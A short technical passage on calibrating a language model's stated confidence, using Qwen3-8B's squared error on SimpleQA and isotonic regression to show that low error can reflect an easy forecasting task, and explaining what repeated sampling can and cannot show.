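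A low squared error can also reflect an easy forecasting task. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, Qwen3-8B's stated confidence had a squared error of 0.467, worse than the random baseline's 0.311. Isotonic regression lowered the model's error to 0.027. The model rarely answers these questions correctly, so giving low confidence on every question produces a low squared error.

Repeatedly sampling a model's answers to a question gives the chance that its next answer will be correct, but not the probability that a particular answer is correct. If 70% of its answers are right, 0.7 is the best forecast before it answers. Once it has given a poor answer, a confidence of 0.1 in that answer may be better, and sampling another 100 answers cannot show whether 0.1 was right.
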